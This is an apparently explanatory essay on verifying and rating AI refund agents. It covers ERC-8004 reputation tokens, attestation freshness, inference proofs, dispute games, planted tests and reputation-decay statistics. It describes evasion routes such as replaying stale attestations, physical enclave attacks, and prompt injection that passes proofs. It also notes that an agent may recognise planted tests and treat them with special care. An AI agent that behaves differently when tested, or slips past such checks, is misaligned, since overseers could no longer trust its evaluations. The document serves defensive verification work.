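Ethereum's *ERC-8004* makes each agent identity a token that its owner can transfer. Feedback attaches to the token's number, so a buyer acquires the seller's ratings. The buyer can then rewrite the file that describes the agent. According to Quicknode (2026), one safeguard is that a transfer clears the wallet address that signs for the agent. The buyer must authorise a new one, which leaves a public trace.

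A shop that watches for transfers can still miss the sale of an agent. A related Ethereum proposal, ERC-8217, lets an operator bind an agent to another token. Whoever buys that token gains control of the agent, but the ownership record under ERC-8004 doesn't change.

An operator about to leave the business has little reason to behave well in its last weeks unless it can sell a name with a clean record. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Tadelis in which private sales create this incentive. But a name is valuable only if its buyer inherits some trust, so resetting trust completely after a sale removes the incentive along with the abuse. For large refunds, a complete reset is still worth it because the buyer could replace everything behind the name on the first day.

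An agent's record can also be split, because ERC-8004 has a separate registry on each blockchain. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to join these registries, describes its author's agent, which has three identities and three unrelated scores. ERC-8004 links the identities only through a list that the operator writes. An operator that moves to a new chain therefore gets no credit for its good ratings and can leave its bad ones behind.

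TAP would give each agent one non-transferable identity, link its registrations through signatures and combine their ratings. Penalties would remain even if the operator later removed a link. But linking is voluntary, so an operator could never link the registry where it behaved badly.

Another flaw is that the combined score, which runs up to 10,000, includes a bonus of 500 points for each chain with ratings, up to 2,000 points. An agent with one perfect rating on each of four chains would score 6,200, more than the 6,100 for an agent with 1,024 ratings averaging 80 out of 100 on a single chain.

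### What each remedy costs

With the $100 daily cap on the bottom rung, each free name is worth up to $300 to a thief, and ten are worth up to $3,000. A slow start therefore needs a combined cap on all unknown newcomers. Starting slowly requires no identification or money, but honest newcomers spend time at the bottom, and a thief with enough names can use up the shared allowance.

An entry fee above $300 would make those thefts unprofitable without requiring anyone to give a name or judge a dispute. It would also keep out a small provider that expects to earn $200 from the shop. Friedman and Resnick show that this exclusion can be severe when some players are rich. In their example, wealthy players feel a fee at a hundredth of its face value, so only a fee above 100 points stops them from cheating for 1 point. Poorer players then stay away, because playing honestly for an average stay is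 worth only 10 points.

A stake burdens honest operators less than a fee because they get it back, though they still have to find the capital. Operators can also post a stake under a pseudonym. But somebody needs the authority to decide when an operator forfeits it, which is why Friedman and Resnick thought fees more practical on the internet. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models how a stake changes the choice between keeping a name and abandoning it.

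Verifying the operator is the most effective way to keep a bad record attached to them, but it also takes away the most privacy unless the verifier uses something like blind signatures. It also excludes people who lack the right documents or bank account. Fisher and McCormack note that banks already check identities in ordinary payment systems, while a payment from a pure cryptocurrency wallet leaves nobody to pursue.

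For refunds of up to $2,000, the shop has good reason to require a verified operator and still start that operator's agent at $20, because a company's documents don't show whether its agent can read an order. A seller of 26-cent data queries can take payment in advance without asking who is buying.

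## Collecting fresh proofs

Some fresh proofs come from the operator's own computers, in a form that is hard to fake. Others come from people who repeat the agent's work or check its results.

### What makes a proof fresh

Suppose the refund agent's provider runs an approved model on Monday, and its server issues a signed report confirming this. On Friday the provider switches to a cheaper model and sends the shop Monday's report again. The signature is still valid, so the shop can detect this replay only if something in the report ties it to a particular time. The IETF's *RFC 9334*, a general architecture for such reports, describes three ways to do this.

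The server can include a signed *timestamp*, so the provider can send one report to a hundred shops without hearing from any of them first. This requires clocks that everyone can trust, but many secure processors have no clock inside the protected area.

The shop can instead send a *nonce*, an unpredictable number that it uses only once. Current systems commonly use this method, according to Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols*. The exchange works as follows:

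1. The shop generates a nonce, notes the time and sends the nonce to the agent's server.
2. The server measures the software it is running, adds the nonce and signs both with a key that the provider cannot extract.
3. The shop checks the signature, compares the nonce with the one it sent, and compares the measurements with those of the approved model and prompt.
4. The shop rejects the report if it took too long to arrive, and never accepts that nonce again.

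Monday's report fails because it contains Monday's nonce, and the provider cannot insert Friday's without invalidating the signature.

The last method uses *epoch identifiers*. A distributor broadcasts a new identifier at regular intervals, for example every five minutes, and every server includes the latest one in its reports. This suits a relying party with thousands of agents, since it doesn't have to send each agent a separate number and remember it. But an attacker who delays the broadcasts to the relying party can make old evidence look current.

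A new signature can also cover old information. The server may have measured its software when it started up and signed the stored result only when the nonce arrived. The IETF document therefore adds two delays together:

time since the shop sent the nonce + age of the measurement at signing < limit

A shop that accepts measurements up to ten minutes old should reject one taken six hours ago, even if the server's reply takes only two seconds. The shop has to trust the server to report the measurement's age correctly. The provider can also change the software a moment after the report, so freshness only shortens the time in which a change can go unnoticed.

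A dishonest provider could also handle refunds on one server and forward the nonce to another that does run the approved model. To prevent this, the shop should accept a refund request only if it is signed with a key that exists solely inside the server that produced the report.

### Hardware attestation

The signed report in this example is a hardware attestation from a trusted execution environment (an isolated part of a processor). Its signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer. If the report's measurement covers the model, prompt and tools, the shop can confirm that it is dealing with the configuration it approved, but the report gives no evidence of how well that configuration handles refunds.

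Attestation adds little overhead, though estimates vary with the hardware and software. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a 4–8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that their server produced 15% fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) per second with one model and 17% fewer with another. They report these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the lower speed.

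*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that confidential computing reduced speed on Nvidia's newer B200 chips by 1–3% with well-tuned software and by 30–40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection holds.

Attestation may not hold against someone with physical access to the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, a cheap attack that defeats the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. In about three minutes, the attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot and takes over the operating system's kernel. Intel (2025) responded that its protections are still not meant to cover such physical attacks. An operator that runs an agent on its own machines has this kind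 of access. Attestation is therefore more convincing when an independent cloud company hosts the agent, because the operator would need that company's help to cheat.

### Proving the model's computation

A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short fingerprint that it cannot later match to other weights. With each reply, the provider sends a proof that the committed weights produced that reply from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

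These proofs became much faster to produce in 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. In November, Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, which handles about 110 tokens a second for the same model on a single H100. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its main costs. That same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a prover for models with about 30 billion weights.

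| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Computing time compared with ordinary serving | 72–94 times | About 90 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Covers random choice of words | No | Yes |

Solberg puts the overhead at 41 to 50 times, but that is relative to Sable's own serving software, which is slower than usual. If the chip rents for $2.50 an hour, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. That would be a quarter of an average x402 payment, but it is small compared with the $4 staff cost per refund, even if the agent calls the model several times.

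By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the next token after a given text, so a reply that the provider cuts short still passes. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops. However, each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and an observer could reconstruct them after about 20,000 proofs. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

Both systems also produce proofs for a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which differs from what most providers run. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. If the refund provider adopts this version to supply proofs, the shop should treat it as a different model and test it again.

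Another approach is to commit to the whole computation but prove only random parts of it. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduced proving time from minutes to milliseconds in this way. If a share σ of the work is bad, the chance that k random samples catch at least one bad part is:

1 − (1 − σ)^k

Ten samples give a 99.9% chance of catching a provider that faked half the work, but only a 65% chance of catching one that faked a tenth of it.

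*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies this to models in the form that providers serve, without revealing the weights or the hidden prompt. It uses 315 samples by default because, with fewer, a provider could generate proofs in private until the samples happened to miss its cheating. The default still lets a provider skip just under half the computation on every reply. Lowering that limit to a tenth requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work. The prototype is still slow, taking 450 seconds to produce one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, in a mode with weaker security.

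### Running the model again

If a model's weights are public, a checker can run the model again and compare the replies. But the replies can differ between runs because rounding errors depend on how the server groups its work. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on one model produced 80 different replies, even with all deliberate randomness turned off. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that widely used serving programs, including vLLM and SGLang, now offer a mode that gives identical results. An exact comparison still requires the same hardware and software on both sides.

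Karvonen and colleagues found a way to tolerate the rounding errors. The provider and the checker share the random seed that determines how the model chooses among likely words. With the same seed, more than 98% of tokens match exactly, and the rest usually have only two or three plausible alternatives. The checker runs its own copy of the model and scores how far each reply departs from that copy's choices. After 300 tokens, this score almost perfectly separated the original model from a version with its weights compressed to four bits. Smaller changes to the model took thousands of tokens to detect, and differences between chips could hide them.

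The method adds no overhead for the provider, and checking a finished reply takes less computing time than generating it, because the checker can process all the tokens at once instead of one by one. But the checker needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed, and a shop that uses an agent built on a closed model has none of these.

Such a shop can still check from the outside whether a model has been swapped. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave replies that were statistically inconsistent with the published weights. Some of those services may have compressed the model to save money, and others may have had a bug.

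*One Token Is Enough* proposes identifying models by how often they give each one-token answer, a method that requires only text output. It argues that such tests must cost only cents for customers to run them continuously. The shop could record these frequencies when it approves the agent and repeat the questions every day. However, a new prompt can shift the answers just as a new model can, so the shop could detect a change but not identify its cause.

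According to the *AViD Workshop 2026* report from the research group FAR.AI, proving which model version is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Such proof would show, for example, whether evaluators' results still apply to the model customers are using.

### Settling a dispute about one step

Having independent checkers re-run every job would at least double the computation. With stake-backed re-execution, the relying party instead accepts the result provisionally and waits for objections. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), calls this optimistic execution delegation.

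The provider posts a stake and publishes its result together with a commitment to every intermediate state of the computation. The commitment prevents the provider from changing its account of the work once a dispute begins. During a challenge window of, for example, 24 hours, anyone can re-run the job and object, usually with a stake of their own. If nobody objects, the result becomes final.

If somebody objects, the two sides agree on the computation's starting state but disagree on its final state. Suppose the computation had 4 billion steps. The provider divides them into eight equal stretches and publishes a fingerprint of the state at the end of each. The challenger picks the first stretch whose fingerprint it disputes. Since both sides accept the state at the beginning of that stretch, the error must lie within it. They then divide its 500 million steps into eight and repeat the process.

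Ten rounds are too few because they can isolate one step among only 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion. Eleven rounds can cover 8¹¹, or about 8.6 billion, so the eleventh round narrows the dispute to a single step. A referee runs that step, and whoever was wrong about it loses their stake.

If the two sides halved the computation each time, they would need 32 rounds. With an hour allowed for each reply, the dispute could last 64 hours instead of 22. But the faster method requires the provider to publish seven new fingerprints per round instead of one, or 77 in total instead of 32.

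The procedure works only if the computation is exactly repeatable, since a rounding difference would otherwise look like fraud. *Verde* (2025), which applies refereed disputes to machine learning, includes a software library for this purpose. The procedure also requires at least one honest party to redo the work, and that party needs to be paid. If fraud is rare, rewards for catching it may not cover the cost of checking. Running the referee on Ethereum adds another difficulty, because Ethereum's programs have no built-in support for the decimal arithmetic that models use.

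With refunds, a challenger would need to see the customer's complaint, which may be private. If the shop pays the refund immediately, the money is gone before the challenge window closes, so the shop must either delay the payment or include the window in its detection time when it calculates its exposure.

### Planted tests and random reviews

All of these methods establish which computation took place, but the shop has to look at the refunds themselves to find out whether they are right.

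The shop can plant test cases, which are invented complaints with known correct answers. One might come from a customer who never returned the goods, and another might contain a hidden instruction to refund the maximum. They can cover rare situations that the shop would otherwise wait months to see. If the cases are equally difficult, the shop can also use them to compare this week's agent fairly with last week's.

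A shop that tests its complaints agent with invented cases needs many of them to detect a small error rate. An agent that gets 1% of cases wrong has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. If each test takes $4 of staff time to prepare, 300 tests cost $1,200. The agent or its provider may also recognise the tests, for example because the invented customers have no purchase history, and handle them with special care. The shop should therefore send the tests through the normal channel, mix them with real complaints and retire them after use.

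A random review of real work avoids this problem if the shop chooses the cases after the agent has acted. If each review costs $4, reviewing 5% of refunds adds an average of 20 cents per refund. At that rate, the shop has a 90% chance of finding at least one bad refund by the time the agent has issued 45 bad ones. Those 45 could cost up to $900 on the bottom rung and $90,000 on the top rung. Reviewing every $2,000 refund makes sense because the review adds only $4.

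If the reviewer reads only the agent's own summary of a complaint, a false summary can make an unjustified refund look correct. The reviewer should start from records that the agent cannot edit, such as the customer's original message and the warehouse's list of returned goods. Even with these records, the reviewer will not be able to tell whether some refunds were justified, such as those where it is unclear if the parcel arrived.

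### Receipts that include a payment

A relying party that has never dealt with an agent may want proof that others have. A receipt signed only by the provider is weak evidence because, as Song points out, the provider is the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. A receipt is more useful if it identifies a payment that anyone can look up. A blockchain record shows the two addresses, the amount and the time. If the receipt also contains hashes of the request and the result, the provider cannot present one payment as evidence of ten jobs.

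A payment receipt shows that money moved in connection with a particular job. It doesn't show that the work was good, or that the payer and the provider are different people. A provider that pays itself loses only the transaction fee, so payment receipts are the cheapest of these proofs to produce and to fake.

### Filecoin's daily proofs

Filecoin, a network on which clients pay companies to store their files, shows how standing can depend on current proof. The companies lock up collateral and must keep proving that they still hold the data. The network checks each sector, a storage unit of 32 or 64 GiB, once every 24 hours. According to Filecoin's *Storage proving*, it divides the day into 48 half-hour windows and assigns each group of sectors to one of them. When a group's window opens, the company receives a cryptographic challenge and must publish a valid proof for those sectors before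 the window closes. If it doesn't, it loses part of its collateral.

The penalties increase with the length of the failure. In 2025, Filecoin's documentation listed the daily fee for an offline sector as 3.51 times the sector's normal daily income. A ten-day outage would cost about 35 days of income. A company that fails to report a fault before the check pays an additional penalty. The fees continue until the company's wallet is empty and the network removes the company. Filecoin also charges a separate fee when a sector leaves the network early, and has since simplified that fee to a fixed percentage.

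The network doesn't expel a company for its first missed proof because, as Filecoin's specification explains, most of a sector's value may be recoverable if the company restores it quickly. But the company cannot offset the fee with years of good service. An upgrade that Filecoin (2026) announced on 27 May lets programs on its blockchain check the status of any sector in real time, so a client could write a contract that pays only while its files are safe.

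A party that relies on an agent can use the same schedule. The shop, for example, could require a new attestation every day and suspend the agent if none arrives, without having to show that anything went wrong. A change in the agent could still go undetected for up to a day, just as a storage company that deletes a file right after a check may have almost 24 hours before the next one.

Filecoin has an easier task, however, because a stored file has one correct state and only someone with the data can answer the challenge. There is no comparable test for a good refund decision. Even for storage, the proof doesn't guarantee that the company will return the file promptly when the client asks.

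### ERC-8004 and its missing registry

Ethereum's ERC-8004 is an attempt to give agents a common place to publish such evidence. It specifies three registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services and the kinds of proof it supports.
- The Reputation Registry holds clients' scores for an agent, which can include a proof of payment.
- The Validation Registry holds the results of independent checks, such as re-execution, cryptographic proof or hardware attestation.

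Under the proposal, security should be proportional to the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to getting a medical diagnosis. Each relying party chooses the evidence it needs.

To use the Validation Registry, an agent's operator names a validator and publishes a link to the inputs and outputs of a job, usually with a fingerprint of the data. The validator returns a score from 0 to 100, where 0 means failure and 100 means success. It can update the score later, for instance after a challenge window closes. The registry stores the latest score and its date, so a relying party can see how old the evidence is.

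This design gives the operator too much control. Only the operator can request a validation, so it can submit its best jobs and choose a friendly validator. A shop can limit its search to validators it trusts, but it can't use the registry to request a check on a job it chooses. The registry also doesn't hold stakes or impose penalties, which are left to each validator's own system.

The more immediate problem is that the Validation Registry is hardly used. As of May 2026, there was no sign of it on any of the three main networks where agents register. A shop that consults ERC-8004 will find identities and ratings, but it has to arrange directly with the provider to get proofs.

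### Correct computation, wrong refund

Suppose a customer sends a forged picture of a broken lamp, and the agent refunds $200 for a lamp that is fine. The shop loses the money even though the attestation confirms that the approved model was running, a cryptographic proof confirms that it produced this decision from this input, and anyone who re-runs the job gets the same answer.

In a similar example from Allen and colleagues, a trusted computer can certify that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is right. Song likewise says that FlashProve-Next cannot prove that information from outside tools is true. A prompt injection would also pass these checks, because the model did correctly process the malicious text as part of its input.

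An agent whose approved prompt favours certain customers would also pass the proofs, so the shop has to read or test a prompt before approving it. Somebody has to ask for the lamp back and look at it to catch the forged picture.

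## Weighing fresh proof against accumulated history

Suppose the shop has compared 50 of the agent's refunds with the returned goods and found nothing wrong. It has to decide how much authority those 50 refunds justify, and whether they will still justify it in a year.

### What a clean record shows

Fifty correct refunds are compatible with a fairly high error rate. If the agent gets each refund wrong with probability p, its chance of getting n in a row right is (1 − p)^n. An agent with a 6% error rate still has about a 5% chance of getting 50 in a row right. The error rate at which a clean run has exactly a 5% chance is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, and a simple formula comes close to it:

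upper limit on the error rate = 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to doctors who see a complication rate of zero. It works for n above about 30. To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000, an agent needs about 3,000 actions without an error.

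With staff who cost $4 per refund, the shop gains from using the agent only if it gets fewer than 2% of $200 refunds wrong, or fewer than 1 in 500 of the $2,000 ones. By the rule of three, showing this takes 150 error-free refunds for the middle rung and 1,500 for the top one. Only checked refunds count, so if the shop reviews 5% of refunds, the agent must issue about 30,000 to reach 1,500.

A shop that insists on a perfect run will also turn away good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 95% chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 refunds, and an agent with a rate of 1 in 10,000 still has a 26% chance. The shop could instead allow one mistake over a longer record, since one error in about 4,750 refunds supports the same limit of 1 in 1,000.

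The formula assumes the actions are independent. If all 50 refunds were for lamps from one faulty batch, the shop has seen the agent handle only one kind of complaint. The formula also assumes the reviewer catches every mistake. If the reviewer catches 80% of them, the limit rises to 3/(0.8n), so 3,000 clean reviews show only that the error rate is below 1 in 800.

The limit is deliberately pessimistic, which makes it risky for comparing agents. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers may mix methods and reach incoherent conclusions. For example, an agent with 50 clean refunds has an upper limit of 6%, while one with four errors in 100 refunds has an observed error rate of 4%. The second agent looks better only because the shop has compared its observed rate with the first agent's upper limit, when its own upper limit is about 9%.

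### The Beta score and its forgetting factor

Many reputation systems turn a record into a single number instead. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula with a firm statistical basis. If r is the amount of good feedback and s the amount of bad, then:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The score is the average of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible success rate is. A newcomer scores 0.5, an agent with seven good results and one bad scores 0.8, and an agent with 50 good results and no bad ones scores 0.981. The same curve gives an upper limit on the error rate, which is again about 6% after 50 clean refunds.

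The average doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An agent can score 0.9 with eight successes and no failures, or with 89 successes and nine failures. Gatta and colleagues' model of agent markets therefore treats a reputation's level and its maturity as separate quantities. The shop can do the same by storing r and s as well as the score.

Jøsang and Ismail also give feedback more weight when the transaction is worth more, so a $200 refund changes the score more than a $2 one. This makes it harder for an agent to build a record on trivial jobs.

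In its plain form, the Beta model has a serious flaw for agents. As ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out, it assumes that each party has a fixed probability of success that never changes. Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. Whenever a new rating arrives, the system multiplies the old totals by λ before adding it:

new r = λ × old r + latest good feedback

The system updates s in the same way. With λ = 1 it keeps every rating, and with λ = 0 it keeps only the latest one.

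Forgetting makes the score respond much faster. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 refunds correctly and then gets every one wrong. Without forgetting, it can issue 333 bad refunds before its score falls below 0.9, compared with five when λ = 0.98.

But forgetting also limits how much good history can count in an agent's favor. If every rating is good, r can never exceed 1/(1 − λ), which is 50 when λ is 0.98. An agent with 10,000 clean refunds then has the same score, 0.981, as an agent with 50 would have in a system that forgets nothing. Its upper limit stays near 6%, so it could never qualify for the $200 rung.

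To let an agent demonstrate an error rate of p, the shop has to set λ above 1 − p/3, which is about 0.9933 for the $200 rung and 0.9993 for the $2,000 rung. At 0.9993, however, an agent that suddenly starts to fail can issue 158 bad refunds before its score drops below 0.9. The shop is better off calculating two scores from the same refunds, one with a long memory to decide promotions and one with a short memory to detect sudden failures.

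### Why recent conduct deserves more weight

An agent can get worse at its job even if the operator keeps the same model and prompt, because the people who try to cheat it learn new tricks. For example, a refund agent's correct decisions from a year ago don't show whether it can detect the forged pictures people send it this month.

An operator can also exploit a good reputation it has already earned. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built partly through honest sales.

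A more patient cheat alternates between good and bad conduct. Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, simulated this in a network of about 1,000 computers that deal with one another. They calculated trust in each period as follows:

trust = α × current conduct + β × past conduct + γ × (current − past)

Conduct is scored from 0 (always dishonest) to 1 (always honest), and the weight on a change in conduct, γ, is larger when conduct gets worse than when it improves. In one set-up, the weight on current conduct (α) was 0.1, the weight on past conduct (β) was 0.9, and γ was 0.2 for a fall and 0.05 for a rise. One entirely dishonest period then lowers a perfect score from 1 to 0.7, while one entirely honest period raises the score of a participant who has always been dishonest only from 0 to 0.15.

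Srivatsa and colleagues measured the penalty for cheating as the average amount by which a cheat's honesty exceeded the trust it received. When cheats switched conduct every 10 periods, memories of 5, 10 and 15 periods produced penalties in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. The 15-period memory, which was longer than the cheats' cycle, was about three times as effective as the 10-period memory, which matched it. Under a simpler model that did not adapt to changes in conduct, there was almost no penalty for cheating.

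A cheat that knows the length of the memory can adjust its cycle to match. A longer memory can counter this but requires more storage and computing. Srivatsa and colleagues reduced both with "fading memories", which keep recent periods in detail and average older ones over increasingly long stretches, so that eight numbers cover about 256 periods. With a plain memory of 10 periods, a participant that had misbehaved for 100 periods could recover its reputation in 10. Fading memories made recovery much slower, though they keep no record of bad conduct after about 256 periods.

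Their measure counts every transaction equally, which is a weakness for a ladder with rising limits. An agent that handles 99 refunds of $20 honestly and steals one of $2,000 is 99% honest by this measure, even though it stole more than half of the money.

### What economic theory predicts

Economists have reached different conclusions about whether a long record keeps a seller honest, largely because their models differ in what buyers can see and whether the seller can change.

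Holmström's 1999 model of managers' careers assumes that nobody, including the manager, knows the manager's ability. Employers see only results, which depend on ability, effort and luck, and they set pay according to the ability they infer. Early in a career, hard work is worthwhile because a good result raises the employers' estimate of ability. As results accumulate, one more hardly changes that estimate, so effort falls. Heinsalu (2018) corrected some mathematical errors in the model in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* and found that its conclusions stay qualitatively the same.

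The Beta score shows the same effect. A failure after 50 successes lowers it by 1.9 percentage points, but a failure after 3,000 lowers it by only 0.03.

Holmström's model fits an agent's operator better than the agent itself. An operator decides how much to spend on testing, monitoring and a good AI model, and the shop cannot see that spending directly. Once the record is long enough, the operator can spend less with little effect on its score. The assumption that ability is fixed fits worst, since operators often replace the AI model. In a version of Holmström's model where ability keeps changing, employers always have something new to learn, so workers keep making some effort.

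Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied a seller who deals with a long line of buyers, each of whom buys once. The seller is either a committed type, who always behaves well, or an ordinary one, who does so only when it pays. In their example, an ordinary seller earns 2 by treating a trusting buyer well, 3 by cheating one, and 1 once buyers stop trusting. Buyers see all past signals of the seller's conduct, but these sometimes make honest conduct look like cheating, or the reverse.

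A patient ordinary seller at first profits from imitating the committed type. After many good signals, however, buyers are so confident that one bad signal barely changes their opinion, so the seller loses almost nothing from an occasional lapse. These lapses add up in the record, and Cripps and colleagues proved that buyers eventually learn the seller's type with probability 1.

Noisy signals are realistic for refunds, since the shop sometimes cannot tell whether a parcel arrived. But the proof concerns the very long run and assumes that the seller's type never changes. A software agent's configuration may change within a year. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a model of lasting reputations should keep renewing buyers' uncertainty about the seller.

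Their result requires noise. If buyers could see every action perfectly, a single lapse would expose the seller, and a good reputation could last. Hardware attestation comes close to showing the shop perfectly which model is running, but the shop still has only noisy signals about the quality of refund decisions.

Ekmekci (2011), in *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, avoided the decline by showing buyers one of a limited number of grades instead of every past signal. Buyers never learn enough from the grade to identify an ordinary seller for certain, but the seller can still lose its grade after a bad result. Ekmekci showed that a suitable system can keep a good reputation valuable to the seller at every point in its history. Buyers must believe from the start that the seller might be the committed type, because otherwise hiding information cannot improve on what the parties could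 achieve without hiding it.

Rungs are a coarse rating of this kind, so the result offers some support for a ladder with three levels instead of a score with four decimal places. But it shows only that a suitable rating system exists and that good conduct is one possible outcome under it. The result also depends on someone keeping the detailed record private. A marketplace can do that, but a public blockchain registry cannot, because anyone can read every rating and calculate a finer score.

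Liu and Skrzypacz (2009), in *Limited Records and Reputation*, assumed that buyers see exactly what the seller did, but only over the last K periods. An opportunistic seller can then cheat, behave well until the cheating drops out of view, and cheat again. Trust builds gradually during the good stretch, even among buyers who know the seller is opportunistic, because they expect the next betrayal to fall on later buyers.

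Blockchains keep old records, but a shop that reads only an agent's last 50 ratings is in the same position as a buyer who can see only recent history. The assumption that actions are observed perfectly fits payments and missed attestations, which are easy to verify, better than it fits judgments about refunds.

In all four models, a seller has the most reason to behave well when the next result can still change its position. A shop can estimate an agent's skill from its whole relevant record, but it should make the agent's authority depend on recent results, however long the record is.

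### Choosing what to discount

The simplest way to favour recent evidence is a *window* that counts only the last N actions or the last few months. Dellarocas (2003) studied systems like eBay's, which publish the total of a seller's ratings over the N most recent periods. Srivatsa and colleagues report that Dellarocas later showed the latest period alone is enough, but they object that this result assumes accurate feedback and rational participants. They argue that a longer history steadies the score when some feedback is wrong.

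Another reason for the shop to keep more than the latest period is to measure how often the agent makes mistakes. A week of refunds is far too small a sample to show an error rate of 1 in 500. Dellarocas was concerned with getting opportunistic sellers to make an effort, and a short record can do that if a bad rating loses them business.

If a window counts actions, an operator can easily push a bad refund out of it. With a 150-action window, the operator could have accomplices submit 150 simple complaints in a day. A window measured in days prevents this, but it may contain very few actions if business is slow. The shop can require both, for example at least 150 checked refunds spread over at least 60 days.

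With *decay*, as in the Beta score, a theft doesn't disappear from the record on a fixed date, so an operator has a harder time planning around it. The shop has to choose the decay rate for each rung because there is a ceiling on what an agent can show.

An *expiry date* suits evidence about a fact that can change all at once. If the provider switched models overnight, yesterday's attestation is worthless as evidence of today's model, whereas an old refund is only slightly weaker evidence of skill than a recent one. The shop can therefore accept an attestation in full until its deadline and ignore it afterwards. It can treat a security certificate the same way, but the certificate should also expire early if the operator changes what the auditor examined.

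Severe failures need a separate record. If λ is 0.98, a proven theft loses nine tenths of its weight after 114 further refunds, so an agent that handles 114 refunds a day would largely repair its score within a day. Srivatsa and colleagues partly address this with an average that gives the most weight to the periods with the worst conduct. The shop could go further and list cases of dishonesty separately, so that no number of correct refunds can offset them. It would have to define these cases in advance, such as falsified logs or refunds to an accomplice, and give the operator a chance to contest them. They belong on the operator's record so that a change of model won't erase them.

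### Counting a check by how much it would catch

Two records of equal length and age can differ in how carefully they were checked. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) presents a reputation framework designed around this difference. Each check adds an entry with the agent, the task, the kind of check, its strength, the outcome, the time, and any later dispute or penalty. The framework ranks checks by strength. In software work, for example, automated code analysis ranks below running tests, which ranks below review by an expert who tries to break the program.

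The framework keeps a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work and gives more weight to strong and recent checks. An integrity breach lowers the score directly and leads to stricter checks on later jobs.

Chishti and colleagues illustrate this with a security audit of a financial program that holds $10 million. One candidate has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests, and 10 security tasks that only automated scanners checked. The other has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers judged 85% of the audits successful. The first candidate would probably rank higher on a single overall score. Under the framework, the debugging does not count and the second candidate ranks higher. The first would either be rejected or have to put up a larger stake.

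This preference is right, but 30 audits are still weak evidence for a job of this size. Even if the second candidate failed only four of them, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 28%. The better of two candidates may still not be good enough, so the project also needs an absolute standard.

The framework's designers have not tested it in experiments, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to measure strength. Weighting the entries requires a number, but a rank shows only that an expert review is worth more than an automated test, not how many tests it is worth.

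That number could be the share of mistakes that a check would catch. The shop could estimate it by planting known errors among the refunds it sends for review. If an automated check catches 20% of bad refunds and a person catches 90%, then 100 clean automated checks count as about 20 perfect ones, and 100 clean human reviews count as about 90. This method fails for mistakes that a check can never catch. A program that compares refunds only with order records will not detect a forged picture, however many refunds it examines.

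### Three thousand old refunds or a hundred new ones

Suppose two providers offer the shop a refund agent. The older agent has 3,000 refunds on its record, all checked and clean, but its provider replaced the model last week. The newer agent has only 100, also all checked and clean, but it handled them all with its current model. The rule of three gives upper limits on the error rate of 0.1% for the older agent and 3% for the newer one, but the 0.1% applies to a model the shop would not be using.

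The shop should still give the 3,000 refunds some weight, because the new model may well perform like the old one. Suppose it puts the chance of this at 50% and, if the new model performs differently, considers every error rate from 0% to 10% equally likely. The veteran's 95% limit is then 9%, three times the newcomer's. Even 100,000 clean refunds with the old model would leave the limit at 9%, because all of the remaining doubt is about the change of model.

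Fresh checks reduce that doubt quickly. The table shows the limits if the shop checks more refunds that each agent handled with its current model, and finds no mistakes.

| Further clean refunds by each agent | Veteran's upper limit | Newcomer's upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 3% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 2% |
| 150 | 0.2% | 1.2% |

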